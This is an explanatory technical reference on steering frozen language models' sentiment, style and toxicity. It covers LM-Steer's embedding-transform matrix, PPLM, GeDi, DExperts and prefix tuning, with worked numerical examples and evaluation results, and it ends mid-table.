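# Steering a language model's stance, style and sentiment without retraining it

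## How a language model chooses words, and where it can be steered

A language model writes by predicting the next piece of text, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that govern those predictions. To make the model sound warmer, more formal or less abusive, a user can ask for that in the prompt or train the weights further. A third method, called steering, leaves the weights alone and alters the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes with as it writes. Steering is appealing partly because the other two methods have drawbacks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of ways to control generated text, point out that further training of very large models takes a lot of computing power, and that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the results considerably. Steering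 also gives the user a number to turn up or down, which a prompt does not.

### From a prompt to the next word

The model first splits the prompt "The soup was" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector, called its input embedding, in a table.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to the token's existing vector. The running total at any layer is the token's hidden state. Each update has two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, which is how the vector at "was" comes to hold information about soup. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both parts in detail. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching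 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

Attention at each word can use only that word and the ones before it, so the vector at "was", the last word, is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. The model predicts the next word from this vector. Its value after the last layer and a rescaling step (layer normalisation) is the context vector, c.

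The model also stores an output word embedding, e, for every token in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of c with each of these, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. This gives one raw score per token, the logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, write the whole step as

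P(v | c) = exp(c·e_v) / Σ_u exp(c·e_u)

where v is the token in question and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and after "The soup was" their logits are 3 for "delicious", 2 for "cold" and 1 for "terrible". The softmax gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding 2 to the logit of "terrible" raises its probability to 42 percent, the same as "delicious", and lowers "cold" to 16 percent even though the logits of those two words haven't changed. Probabilities must sum to one, so making some words more likely always makes the rest less likely overall.

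Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive text, so most systems draw at random from the model's probability distribution instead. A temperature setting makes the distribution sharper or flatter before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The chosen token is added to the prompt and the procedure runs again, so a small change in one token's probability can change all the text that follows.

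A language model forms its prediction gradually across its layers. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained simple maps to predict the model's final choice from the hidden state at each layer, for eight models of 1 to 32 billion weights. In the earliest layers, the top prediction matched the final choice at about 20 percent of positions, and this rose to 35 percent over roughly the first fifth of the layers. The middle layers, 59 percent of the total on average, sort among the candidates. The remaining layers align the hidden state with the output embedding of the chosen word. Before those final layers, comparing a hidden state directly with the output embeddings reveals almost nothing about the choice. A change in the middle layers therefore takes effect while the model still has several candidates, and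 a direction associated with positive words in the final layers need not be associated with them in the middle layers.

### Four places to intervene

The path from prompt to word offers four points at which someone can condition a model whose weights stay frozen.

| Place | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| Input vectors | Extra learned vectors join the prompt's embeddings before the model processes them. |
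| Hidden states | A steering vector v, multiplied by a strength α, adds to the hidden states at one or more layers. |
| Output word embeddings | Each embedding e becomes e + εWe, so that c meets a slightly different vector for every word. |
| Logits | Each token's score goes up or down after the dot product and before the softmax. |

Wang and colleagues divide steering methods into prompting, manipulating the model's internal states, and decoding. The output word embeddings, which sit between the hidden states and the logits, need a separate row because Han and colleagues' method, LM-Steer, acts on them.

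More computation follows a change inside the model's layers than a change to the logits. A vector added at layer 10 passes through every later layer, and later tokens can pick it up through attention. A change to the logits affects one choice of word, and it affects later text only through that word.

Adding a fixed vector w to the context vector c, near the top of the model, changes a word's logit from c·e to (c + w)·e = c·e + w·e. The added term, w·e, does not depend on c, so it is the same for a given word in every context. The vector therefore acts as a static word bias, a list of words to favour or avoid. Han and colleagues use this to argue that LM-Steer can do more, since its added term, ε c·We, does depend on the context. Their argument does not apply to a vector added at a lower layer, because later layers transform it together with the rest of the hidden state, and its effect on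 a word's logit can differ from one context to the next.

### What "without retraining" means

Steering a model "without retraining" means leaving its own weights unchanged. The method can still involve learning from data. LM-Steer, for example, trains the matrix W on labelled texts. For GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million weights, W has 1.6 million entries, about 0.2 percent as many. The stored embeddings do not change, and setting ε to zero restores the original model exactly.

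Other methods require no training. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) ran tens of thousands of emotion-labelled Reddit comments through a model and averaged the hidden states for each emotion. To get a vector for joy, they subtracted the mean of the other emotions' averages from the joy average. Once the comments are labelled and the hidden states recorded, the method requires only arithmetic.

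ROME, a method for changing the facts a model has stored, falls outside the definition because it rewrites some of the weights, though Wang and colleagues discuss it alongside steering vectors. Many other methods do fit the definition. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) lists examples ranging from gradients applied during generation to direct edits of the logits, all of which can materially change the behaviour of a frozen model.

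### The properties to control

A condition is the property that the text should have. The same remark can appear under opposite conditions:

| Condition | One way | The other way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment: how positive or negative a text is | "The soup was a delight." | "The soup was a letdown." |
| Style: how something is said (here, formality) | "We regret that the train will depart late." | "Sorry, train's running late." |
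| Stance: the position taken on a named target (here, a congestion charge) | "The congestion charge will make the centre liveable." | "The congestion charge will kill the shops in the centre." |
| Toxicity: insulting, hateful or otherwise abusive language | "I think this comment is wrong." | "Only an idiot would write this comment." |

Terminology varies between papers. Diallo and colleagues treat emotion, sentiment, politeness and formality all as kinds of style. They suggest thinking of style as a filter over fixed content, which changes the phrasing but not the facts.

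Real output is less tidy. For one of their prompts, the model had to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s. Without steering, it wrote about an office job, spaghetti and meatballs, and *The Cosby Show*. Steered towards anger, it described children wearing the same clothes every day because their parents couldn't afford new ones, and a mother doing the laundry by hand. Steered towards joy, it described the family spending the afternoon in the park. The anger vector made the family poor, which changes the facts rather than the phrasing.

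The toxicity steering of Han and colleagues had a similar effect. They had GPT-2 Large continue the same opening at seven steering values. At the toxic end, it wrote "What moron said that stupid comment." With no steering, the sentence was about car engines, and at the non-toxic end it was about Netflix. Moving away from the toxic end removed the insults but also changed the subject.

### How researchers measure the result

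Researchers usually measure control with a classifier, a second model trained to recognise the property being steered. For toxicity, Han and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and scored every continuation from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier. They report the highest score per prompt, averaged over prompts, and how often scores above 0.5 occur. For sentiment, they report the percentage of continuations that a classifier labels positive. Unsteered GPT-2 gets 50 percent on neutral prompts, 99 percent on positive ones and 0 percent on negative ones, so readers need to know the type of prompt to interpret a sentiment result.

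Classifiers make mistakes. The emotion classifier that Diallo and colleagues used had a reported accuracy of 66 percent over six emotions. As they steered harder towards anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose past 0.5. Human readers did notice the anger, and their average rating for it rose from 0.91 to 3.10 on a scale of 0 to 7.

Text quality needs measures of its own, and perplexity is the most common. A reference model reads the finished text and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it:

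perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens) )

for a text of N tokens. A value of 25 means that the reference model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The reference model must not itself be under the influence of the steering, or it would find the steered text natural. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore removes the steering before it computes the score. Values from different papers do not compare. Unsteered text averages 2.27 in that paper, while GPT-2 scores 25.45 in the LM-Steer tests, but the reference models and the texts differ, and the formula may too.

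Low perplexity also doesn't prove that a text is well written, because repetition is easy to predict. Dist-n measures repetition by dividing the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) in a text by its total number of n-grams. One of the steered GPT-2 outputs reads "What's on your mind? What's on your mind?" Four of its eight words are distinct, so its Dist-1 is 0.5. Four of its seven word pairs are distinct, so its Dist-2 is about 0.57.

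Neither measure shows whether a text makes sense, so many recent papers use another language model as a judge. The *Spillover-Aware* paper has GPT-4o rate fluency from 1 to 5 and instructs it to disregard the content. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) sensibly checks its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by having it also rate 259 passages from Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*. These averaged 4.91 for coherence, compared with 3.5 for text from the eight steering settings that the paper went on to use.

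Human ratings are still the standard that automatic scores are meant to approximate, but they are expensive and noisy. Han and colleagues had four students compare 50 outputs in pairs. Diallo and colleagues collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Individual raters agreed with one another only modestly (reliability of 0.24 to 0.43 for five of the six emotions, where 1 is perfect agreement), but averages over ten raters were much more reliable, at 0.71 to 0.87. Raters hardly perceived the sixth emotion, surprise. The averaged ratings tracked the emotion classifier's scores closely for disgust, fear and sadness and more loosely for joy and anger.

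### Why strength and quality belong together

A sentiment classifier may well give the word "terrible" repeated twenty times the top score for negative sentiment. Anyone who looks only at the control score will therefore be tempted to keep increasing the steering strength, and past some point the text becomes incoherent.

LM-Steer shows a mild version of this tradeoff. On the detoxification development set, raising the steering value from its default to eight times that value cut the average maximum toxicity from 0.542 to 0.306, but raised perplexity from 24.2 to 31.3 and lowered Dist-2 from 0.85 to 0.80. Han and colleagues chose five times the default, which gave a toxicity of 0.370 and a perplexity of 26.4.

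The loss in text quality can be much larger. When Diallo and colleagues steered towards disgust at a strength of 0.25, readers rated the disgust at 4.54 and the text's comprehensibility at 4.66. At 0.35, disgust rose only to 4.86, while comprehensibility fell to 2.77. Perceived joy fell from 4.63 to 3.83 when the strength of steering towards joy increased from 0.30 to 0.35. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports an even steeper drop in quality for a steering vector on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Doubling the strength raised the score for the target concept from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered a combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25.

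Moderate steering can reduce fluency only slightly, however. In the *Spillover-Aware* tests, average fluency fell from 4.16 without steering to 3.98 with it, a drop that a reader might not notice.

Many papers handle the trade-off by setting a minimum for quality and looking for the best control that meets it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) picks the layer and strength that express the trait most strongly while keeping the average coherence score at 75 or higher. The *Typhoon* paper tried 224 combinations of layer and strength and kept only those that averaged above 2.5 for coherence. The most effective combinations were in the middle layers at fairly high strengths, where coherence had already declined, so the choice of minimum partly determines how much control such a paper can report.

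## Guided decoding and learned prompts

Before LM-Steer, researchers mostly controlled frozen language models with guided decoding or learned prompts. In guided decoding, a second and often much smaller model influences each word the main model generates. Learned prompts are trained vectors that sit in front of the text, where a written prompt would go.

### PPLM: changing the model's stored activations

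Bayes' rule gives a recipe for producing text with a chosen property:

P(text | property) ∝ P(text) · P(property | text)

The language model supplies P(text) and a classifier supplies P(property | text), so the language model doesn't need retraining. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that applies this idea by adjusting the vectors that attention uses.

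At each layer, attention computes three vectors from a token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, which gives a set of weights that sum to one, and then adds up the values in those proportions. Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. PPLM alters this store before each new word:

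1. The model predicts the next word as usual, and the classifier estimates how likely the text is to have the property.
2. The method computes the gradient of that estimate, which is the direction of change in the stored keys and values that would raise it fastest. It moves them a small step that way, and repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. The model predicts again from the altered store, and the next word comes from the new distribution.

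If H is the store, ΔH the change to it and s the step size, each step is

ΔH ← ΔH + s · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log P(property | H + ΔH)

and γ controls how far the method evens out large and small gradients. Without a brake, this soon produces text that satisfies the classifier but reads badly. PPLM therefore adds a penalty for moving the word probabilities far from the original ones. It also draws each word from a blend of the steered and unsteered distributions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the steered one.

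The classifier can be very small. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues used a list of words, which needed no training. For sentiment, they trained a single layer on film reviews, with about 1,000 weights per attribute. When they steered the model towards positive sentiment, it continued the opening "The potato" with a much-loved chip recipe. When they steered it towards negative sentiment, it continued the same opening with a warning that potatoes can kill you, and turned "The chicken" into a report on chickenpox.

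Human annotators judged whether the outputs had the intended sentiment and how fluent they were:

| Method | Intended sentiment | Fluency (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, one sample | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several samples | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| PPLM, one sample | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of several samples | 73.7% | 3.29 |

"Best" here means the sample that the classifier scored highest, after a filter for repetition. For sentiment, generating several ordinary texts and keeping the best one worked about as well as the gradient steps, and the result read better. For topics, choosing among samples raised the share of on-topic texts only from 11.1 to 15.8 percent, while the gradient steps alone raised it to 46.9 percent. Unsteered GPT-2 writes something negative fairly often but rarely writes about space, so there is seldom an on-topic sample to choose.

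PPLM also reduced toxicity from 63.6 to 4.6 percent of samples when the prompts were strings that an attacker had optimised to provoke racist output. The effect was less clear on three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group. Toxicity fell from 10 to 6 percent on one and from 12 to 4 percent on another, but rose from 8 to 10 percent on the third.

The main practical problem is speed. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM on GPT-2 XL, against 0.06 seconds for the model alone. At those rates, a 256-token text takes about 13 minutes with PPLM and 15 seconds without it.

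### GeDi: reweighting words by Bayes' rule

A classifier could also guide generation by scoring the text with each possible next word added. An ordinary classifier would have to run once for each possible word, and vocabularies typically have more than 20,000 entries. GeDi gets all the scores from two runs of a small language model.

The small model is class-conditional, which means that it learned from labelled texts, each with a control code such as "positive" or "negative" in front. GeDi runs it once with each code. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives, for every candidate word,

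P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / [P(text | positive) + P(text | negative)]

where "text" includes the candidate. (In practice Krause and colleagues also adjust for the length of the text.) The new probability of the word is proportional to

P_LM(word) · P(positive | text)^ω

where P_LM is the main model's probability and ω, a number above 1, sets the strength. A further filter removes candidates that score badly for the desired class, while keeping a minimum share of the total probability.

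Suppose the small model learned from film reviews and the text so far is neutral. The small model gives "cinematic" a probability of 0.10 under both codes, "wonderful" 0.04 under positive and 0.01 under negative, and "dreadful" the reverse. Bayes' rule then gives these words scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. If the main model gave "wonderful" and "dreadful" equal probability, an ω of 2 would make "wonderful" 16 times as likely as "dreadful". "Cinematic" is typical of film reviews, but it gets no advantage from this because it is equally common in positive and negative ones.

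This cancelling matters a good deal in practice. Krause and colleagues had models continue the openings of book chapters. When the class-conditional model wrote the positive continuations itself, annotators thought 61 percent of them resembled film reviews, compared with 2 percent when it only guided GPT-2 XL. On a positivity scale of 1 to 5, the guided texts averaged 3.65 when steered towards positive sentiment and 1.98 when steered towards negative, compared with 3.18 for unsteered GPT-2 XL. Texts steered with PPLM averaged 3.53 and 2.62.

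Annotators' average toxicity rating fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale of 1 to 3, with no loss of linguistic quality. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, more than 30 times faster than PPLM.

### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small language models instead of one with two codes. They fine-tuned an "expert" on text with the desired property and an "anti-expert" on text with the opposite one. All three models read the same text, and the method combines their logits:

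z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the main model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. With α = 2, two candidate words might come out like this:

| Word | Main model (z) | Expert (z⁺) | Anti-expert (z⁻) | Result (z′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idiot | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 + 2(−1.0 − 2.0) = −4.0 |
| person | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 + 2(1.0 − 0.5) = 2.5 |

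If these were the only two words in the vocabulary, the probability of "idiot" would fall from 62 percent to about 0.2 percent.

DExperts multiplies each word's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescales. GeDi does something similar, but the two methods differ for words that strongly suit the desired property. Ignoring the exponents, and considering a single word with equal prior probabilities for the two classes, a word that is 100 times as likely under the desired property gets a factor of 100 from DExperts and 0.99 from GeDi. A word that is 100 times less likely gets about 0.01 from both. GeDi therefore works mainly by suppressing unwanted words, while DExperts also promotes wanted ones. To avoid promoting nonsense, Liu and colleagues first apply top-p sampling to the main model and use the experts to reweight only the remaining words.

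The correction depends on context, unlike a static word bias. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", after which a toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his". Neither word could go on a blacklist, but DExperts can lower the probability of "her" in this sentence without changing it elsewhere.

On GPT-2 Large, DExperts reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.314 and raised perplexity from 25 to 32. Generating text with the non-toxic expert alone reduced toxicity only to 0.485, so most of the gain came from subtracting the anti-expert. Using only the anti-expert, with the main model in the expert's place, gave 0.352 but raised perplexity to 52. The experts could be much smaller than the main model. Those built on GPT-2 Small reduced toxicity slightly more than those built on GPT-2 Large, though the text was less fluent. About 650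 toxic comments were enough training data for DExperts to match GeDi.

Sentiment was harder to steer when the prompt already had the opposite sentiment than when it was neutral. With α = 3.2, DExperts made 94 percent of continuations positive after neutral prompts, but only 36 percent after negative ones. GeDi reached 27 percent on the negative prompts and PPLM 9 percent. Using the positive expert alone gave a higher rate than any of these methods, 44 percent, but its perplexity was 64, compared with 46 for DExperts.

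Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a simpler method that reweights the output probabilities, and concluded that shifting activations, as PPLM does, works better. But GeDi and DExperts also act only on the output, and both beat PPLM in these tests. The simpler method probably did worse because it scored words crudely, rather than because it acted on the output.

PPLM's toxicity results are a reason to treat all such comparisons with caution. PPLM worked very well against attack strings in its own paper, but in tests by Liu and colleagues it barely lowered average maximum toxicity, from 0.527 without steering to 0.520. The two evaluations used different prompts, model sizes and measures of toxicity.

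In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran 12 systems, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, on the same datasets for sentiment, topic and keywords. For sentiment and topic, they averaged the outputs of three classifiers, since a single classifier can favour one system. The results differed substantially from the published ones, mostly for the worse, so the scores papers report for their own methods are probably too favourable.

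### Prompt tuning and prefix tuning

A written prompt can only use the input embeddings of real tokens. Prompt tuning, or soft prompting, instead places a few trainable vectors before the embeddings of the text and adjusts them by gradient descent to make a set of example texts as probable as possible. If the examples are positive reviews, the vectors come to act as a prompt for positive text, though they need not correspond to any words.

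Prefix tuning (Li and Liang, 2021) learns vectors for every layer of the model. At each layer, these vectors replace the hidden states at the start of the text, and all later tokens can attend to them. Training was unstable when Li and Liang adjusted the vectors directly, so they generated them from a smaller matrix through a feed-forward network, which they discarded after training. The remaining vectors are about 0.1 percent of the model's size.

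Every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but the reverse is not true in either case. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) compared written and soft prompts on LLaMA-7B. Using each of the model's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt produced 24,426 distinct completions. A non-exhaustive search using a single freely chosen vector as the prompt found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences.

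Li and Liang tested prefix-tuning on describing tables and summarising news, not on sentiment or toxicity. It matched full fine-tuning on the tables and fell slightly short on the summaries. Prefixes don't have to correspond to real words, but the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) notes that, when training data are scarce, they are more sensitive to their starting values than prompts made of real words are.

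Qian and colleagues (2022) adapted prefixes to conditions such as sentiment and toxicity. A plain prefix for positive text learns only from positive examples. Their contrastive prefixes take the relationship between conditions into account, so that the positive prefix can also learn from what distinguishes positive from negative text. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) compared both kinds with guided decoding on GPT-2 models:

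| Method | Sentiment relevance | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 52.9 | 68.5 |
| Plain prefix | 71.9 | 21.8 |
| Contrastive prefix | 78.7 | 23.1 |
| DExperts | 82.0 | 41.6 |
| GeDi | 97.3 | 127.1 |

The prefixes gave weaker control and much more predictable text. Their perplexity was lower than that of unsteered GPT-2, which may mean only that they moved the model towards a narrow, easily predicted kind of writing. The paper's own variant of contrastive prefixes reached a relevance of 89.0 at almost the same perplexity, so the gap in control could be narrowed. *LiFi* (2024), a later paper on control codes, still describes prefix methods as efficient but lacking in control strength. It also mentions DisCup, which combines the two approaches by training a learned prompt to reproduce next-word probabilities that a classifier has adjusted, as in guided decoding.

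### What a prefix can change

Petrov and colleagues worked out what a prefix does inside a single attention layer. Suppose that, without a prefix, the token at position i puts attention weight A_ij on the token at position j, and that the layer's output at i is t_i. Adding one prefix vector s, which receives weight a_i, changes these to

A′_ij = (1 − a_i) A_ij

t′_i = a_i W_V s + (1 − a_i) t_i

where W_V is the matrix that turns vectors into values. In "The soup was", the token "was" might put weights of 0.6 on "soup", 0.3 on "The" and 0.1 on itself. If the prefix takes a weight of 0.2, the others shrink to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. "Soup" still gets twice the weight of "The", and no choice of prefix can change that ratio in this layer. All the prefix can do is mix in W_V s, a vector whose direction is the same whatever the text. A longer prefix offers more directions to mix, but in the cases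 that Petrov and colleagues examined, training made little use of them.

They then tested this limit on small models. A one-layer model trained to sort numbers in ascending order could not learn descending order from a prefix (0 percent correct), while full fine-tuning reached 85 percent. Descending order requires a new attention pattern, in which the model attends to the largest numbers first. Another model was trained on four tasks with no signal for which one to do, so it chose among them at random. A prefix trained for one of the tasks made the model do that task correctly at least 90 percent of the time.

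Prefixes could also combine familiar tasks. A 40-layer model had already learned to sort and to add one. With a trained prefix, it did both together with 93 percent accuracy, but it reached only 1 percent on a new counting task. LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, reached 92 percent on that task in a smaller model, using the same number of trainable parameters.

Controlling sentiment or formality looks much more like choosing among familiar tasks than reversing a sort. A model trained on web text can already write angry reviews and formal letters, and the prefix only has to make one of these more likely. The relevance scores of 72 and 79 fit this reading, as both are well above unsteered GPT-2's 53. A prefix might not be able to produce a style that is very rare in the training data, though the toy experiments cannot show where that limit lies in a large model. Genewein, Ruoss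 and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a prompt as evidence that a trained model uses to infer its task, and show that some target tasks require changes to the weights.

The single-layer result is also easy to overstate, because the vector that the prefix mixes in becomes part of the next layer's input, and Petrov and colleagues show that it can change the attention pattern there. An earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the 2024 version changed this to "potentially less expressive".

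In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that prefixes change attention considerably in large models and still perform badly, so they argue that attention patterns are the wrong explanation for the weak results. They blame competition between the prefix and the text, whose attention weights must sum to one. If every vector attracted equal attention, a ten-vector prefix would receive half the weight beside ten tokens of text and 1 percent beside 990. The prefix may therefore overwhelm a short text and have little effect on a long one. They avoid this competition by adding the learned component's contribution to the attention output separately.

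This implies that a prefix for a cheerful tone could weaken over a long text, but Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test that. In their closest experiment, models named the emotion in a comment after training on one example per emotion. LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 5.6 percent with a prefix and 36.2 percent with LoRA. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 21.2 percent with a prefix and 26.8 percent with LoRA. Recognising an emotion is a different task from writing in it, and the researchers were also proposing a replacement for prefix tuning. They note that few people now use prefixes with leading models.

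### What each method requires

| Method | What the user prepares | Access to the main model | Extra work for each word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPLM | A word list, or labelled texts and a one-layer classifier | Stored activations and gradients | Several forward and backward passes |
| GeDi | Labelled texts and a class-conditional language model | Next-word probabilities | Two passes of the smaller model |
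| DExperts | Texts of each kind, an expert and an anti-expert | Next-word logits or log probabilities | One pass of each expert |
| Prompt and prefix tuning | Example texts and a training run through the frozen model | Gradients in training, then a way to insert vectors | Attention to a few extra positions |

GeDi and DExperts can steer a model whose internals are hidden, as long as the smaller models share its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues showed this with GPT-3 Ada, a commercial model that exposed only the probabilities of its 100 most likely next tokens. Reordering those tokens was enough to reduce average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293. PPLM and learned prefixes could not have worked on GPT-3 Ada because they need access to a model's internals.

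## Steering by transforming the output word embeddings

GeDi and DExperts correct a model's word scores by running further language models at every step. LM-Steer computes its correction from two vectors the main model already has, the context vector c and the word's output embedding e, and adds only one trained matrix. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) first released the method as *LM-Switch*. Han and colleagues renamed it LM-Steer for the version that appeared at ACL, a conference on language processing, in August 2024.

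### The formula

A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. LM-Steer's matrix W has as many rows and columns as an embedding has entries, which is 1,280 for GPT-2 Large. The method replaces every output embedding e with

e + εWe = (I + εW)e

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The token's logit used to be c·e, and it becomes

c·(e + εWe) = c·e + ε cᵀWe

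The added term cᵀWe is a single number, the sum of c_i W_ij e_j over all entries i of the context vector c and all entries j of the word's embedding e. Suppose c_i is high when the text calls for an opinion and e_j is high for pleasant words. A positive W_ij then makes pleasant words more likely where the text calls for an opinion and has little effect elsewhere. The entries of real vectors seldom have such clear meanings, so a trained W has to combine many of them.

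The steering value ε scales the added term, and a negative ε reverses it. Doubling W and halving ε changes nothing, because only their product enters the formula. Han and colleagues chose their default training value, 0.001, more or less arbitrarily. A steering value of 0.005 is therefore five times the strength used in training, and the same value can have a stronger effect in one steer than in another.

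### Training the matrix

Training requires texts with the desired property and, if possible, texts with the opposite one. The model processes the positive texts with its embeddings shifted by +εW and the negative texts with them shifted by −εW. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts only W to make the words in these texts as probable as possible.

The proofs in *LM-Switch* include the gradient of this objective, which shows what each word in the training data contributes. For a word o in a positive text, the gradient of its log probability with respect to W is

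ε c (e_o − ē)ᵀ

where ē is the average of all the output embeddings, weighted by the probabilities that the model gave them. Take the positive review "The soup was lovely". The update multiplies the context vector after "was" by the difference between "lovely" and what the model expected, and adds the resulting table to W. If a later context is c′, this one update changes the added term for a word with embedding e in proportion to

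(c′·c) × ((e_lovely − ē)·e)

The change is large only if the new context resembles the old one and the word resembles "lovely". A negative review that ends in "awful" contributes with the opposite sign, so it makes words like "awful" less likely in such contexts when ε is positive. (Adam, the training algorithm, also rescales the steps entry by entry.)

An update for one word therefore spreads to others. GPT-2 describes each of its roughly 50,000 tokens with only 1,280 numbers, so the embeddings cannot all be independent. Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *LM-Steer*, the slides for the conference version, that this forces words to be related. Making "idiot" less likely will usually make "fool" less likely too, even if "fool" never occurs in the training texts. This helps a steer learn from little data, but the change can also spread to harmless words with similar embeddings.

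Training texts differ from ordinary text in ways that have nothing to do with the condition. The sentiment data consist of film reviews, so "film" and "plot" are unusually common in both the positive and the negative texts. W cannot fit this properly, since whatever makes "film" more likely at +ε makes it less likely at −ε. If one class had more texts than the other, W would even pick up some of the film vocabulary as a sign of that class. Han and colleagues therefore train a second, "dummy" matrix alongside W. It keeps the same sign for both classes and absorbs what they share:

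- positive texts: ε(W + W_dummy)
- negative texts: ε(−W + W_dummy)

(The appendix prints the first expression for both classes, but this must be a mistake, since positive and negative texts would then train W in the same way.) The formula for generation contains only W. GeDi uses Bayes' rule for the same purpose.

For GPT-2 Large, the two matrices have about 3.3 million entries in total, half of them in W. Training starts from small random values, takes 1,000 steps, and can run on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

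Using one matrix with two signs assumes that the two ends of a condition have exactly opposite effects. If +ε raises the logit of "lovely" by 0.4 in some context, −ε must lower it by 0.4 in that context. This seems reasonable for positive and negative sentiment. It is less obvious for toxicity, because the absence of insults is not a style of its own. The assumption may partly explain why GPT-2 wrote about Netflix when steered far from the toxic end.

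### Transforming the context vector instead

The code that Han and colleagues used never touches the embeddings. It computes

c′ = c + εWc

and takes the dot product of c′ with the original embeddings. Since (Wc)·e equals cᵀWᵀe, this gives the same logits as the formula above with Wᵀ, the transpose of W, in place of W. (Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns.) The difference has no effect on what the method can do, because training can find Wᵀ as easily as W. It does matter to anyone who copies a trained matrix from one program to another, or who wants to inspect it.

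One reason for working this way is that it takes less computation. For GPT-2 Large, multiplying W by all 50,000 embeddings takes about 82 billion multiplications, while multiplying it by one context vector takes 1.6 million. The context vector changes with every word, so the smaller calculation has to be repeated each time, and Han and colleagues found that generation took 1.24 times as long as usual. They note that a user who settles on one value of ε can avoid this slowdown by transforming the embeddings once and storing them.

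The other reason is that many models use a single table for both input and output embeddings. Overwriting that table would also change the embeddings of the prompt. Transforming c leaves the table unchanged, so the steering affects only the choice of the next word.

Han and colleagues left open how steering through the output embeddings compares with steering through the input embeddings. In *Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations*, Tavares, Semedo and colleagues use TinyTE, which shifts the input embeddings and leaves the hidden layers unchanged. They report competitive performance while training about 0.0001 percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Like a vector added at a lower layer, even a constant shift at the input can have different effects in different contexts, whereas at the output any dependence on context has to come from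 W.

### Why a matrix does more than a vector

Adding a fixed vector w to the context vector gives each word a static bias, w·e, as the first section of this reference explained. LM-Steer also adds a vector to c, but the vector depends on c. A small example shows the difference. Take a model with three words and vectors of three entries, and let W include the factor ε:

| Word | Embedding |
| --- | --- |
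| awful | (2, −1, 0) |
| lovely | (2, 1, 0) |
| table | (0, 0, 2) |

The first entry marks words that express a judgement, the second measures how pleasant a word is, and the third marks words for objects. Context A is (1, 0, 0), where the next word is likely to express a judgement, as after "The soup was". Context B is (0, 0, 1), where the next word is likely to be an object, as after "She put the soup on the".

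Let W have a single non-zero entry, W₁₂ = 1. The added term cᵀWe is then c₁ × e₂, the first entry of the context times the second entry of the word. In context A, this is −1 for "awful", +1 for "lovely" and 0 for "table", so the logits change from 2, 2 and 0 to 1, 3 and 0. In context B, c₁ is zero and nothing changes. The fixed vector w = (0, 1, 0) adds the same −1, +1 and 0, but does so in both contexts. After the softmax, the probabilities are:

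| Context | Steering | awful | lovely | table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
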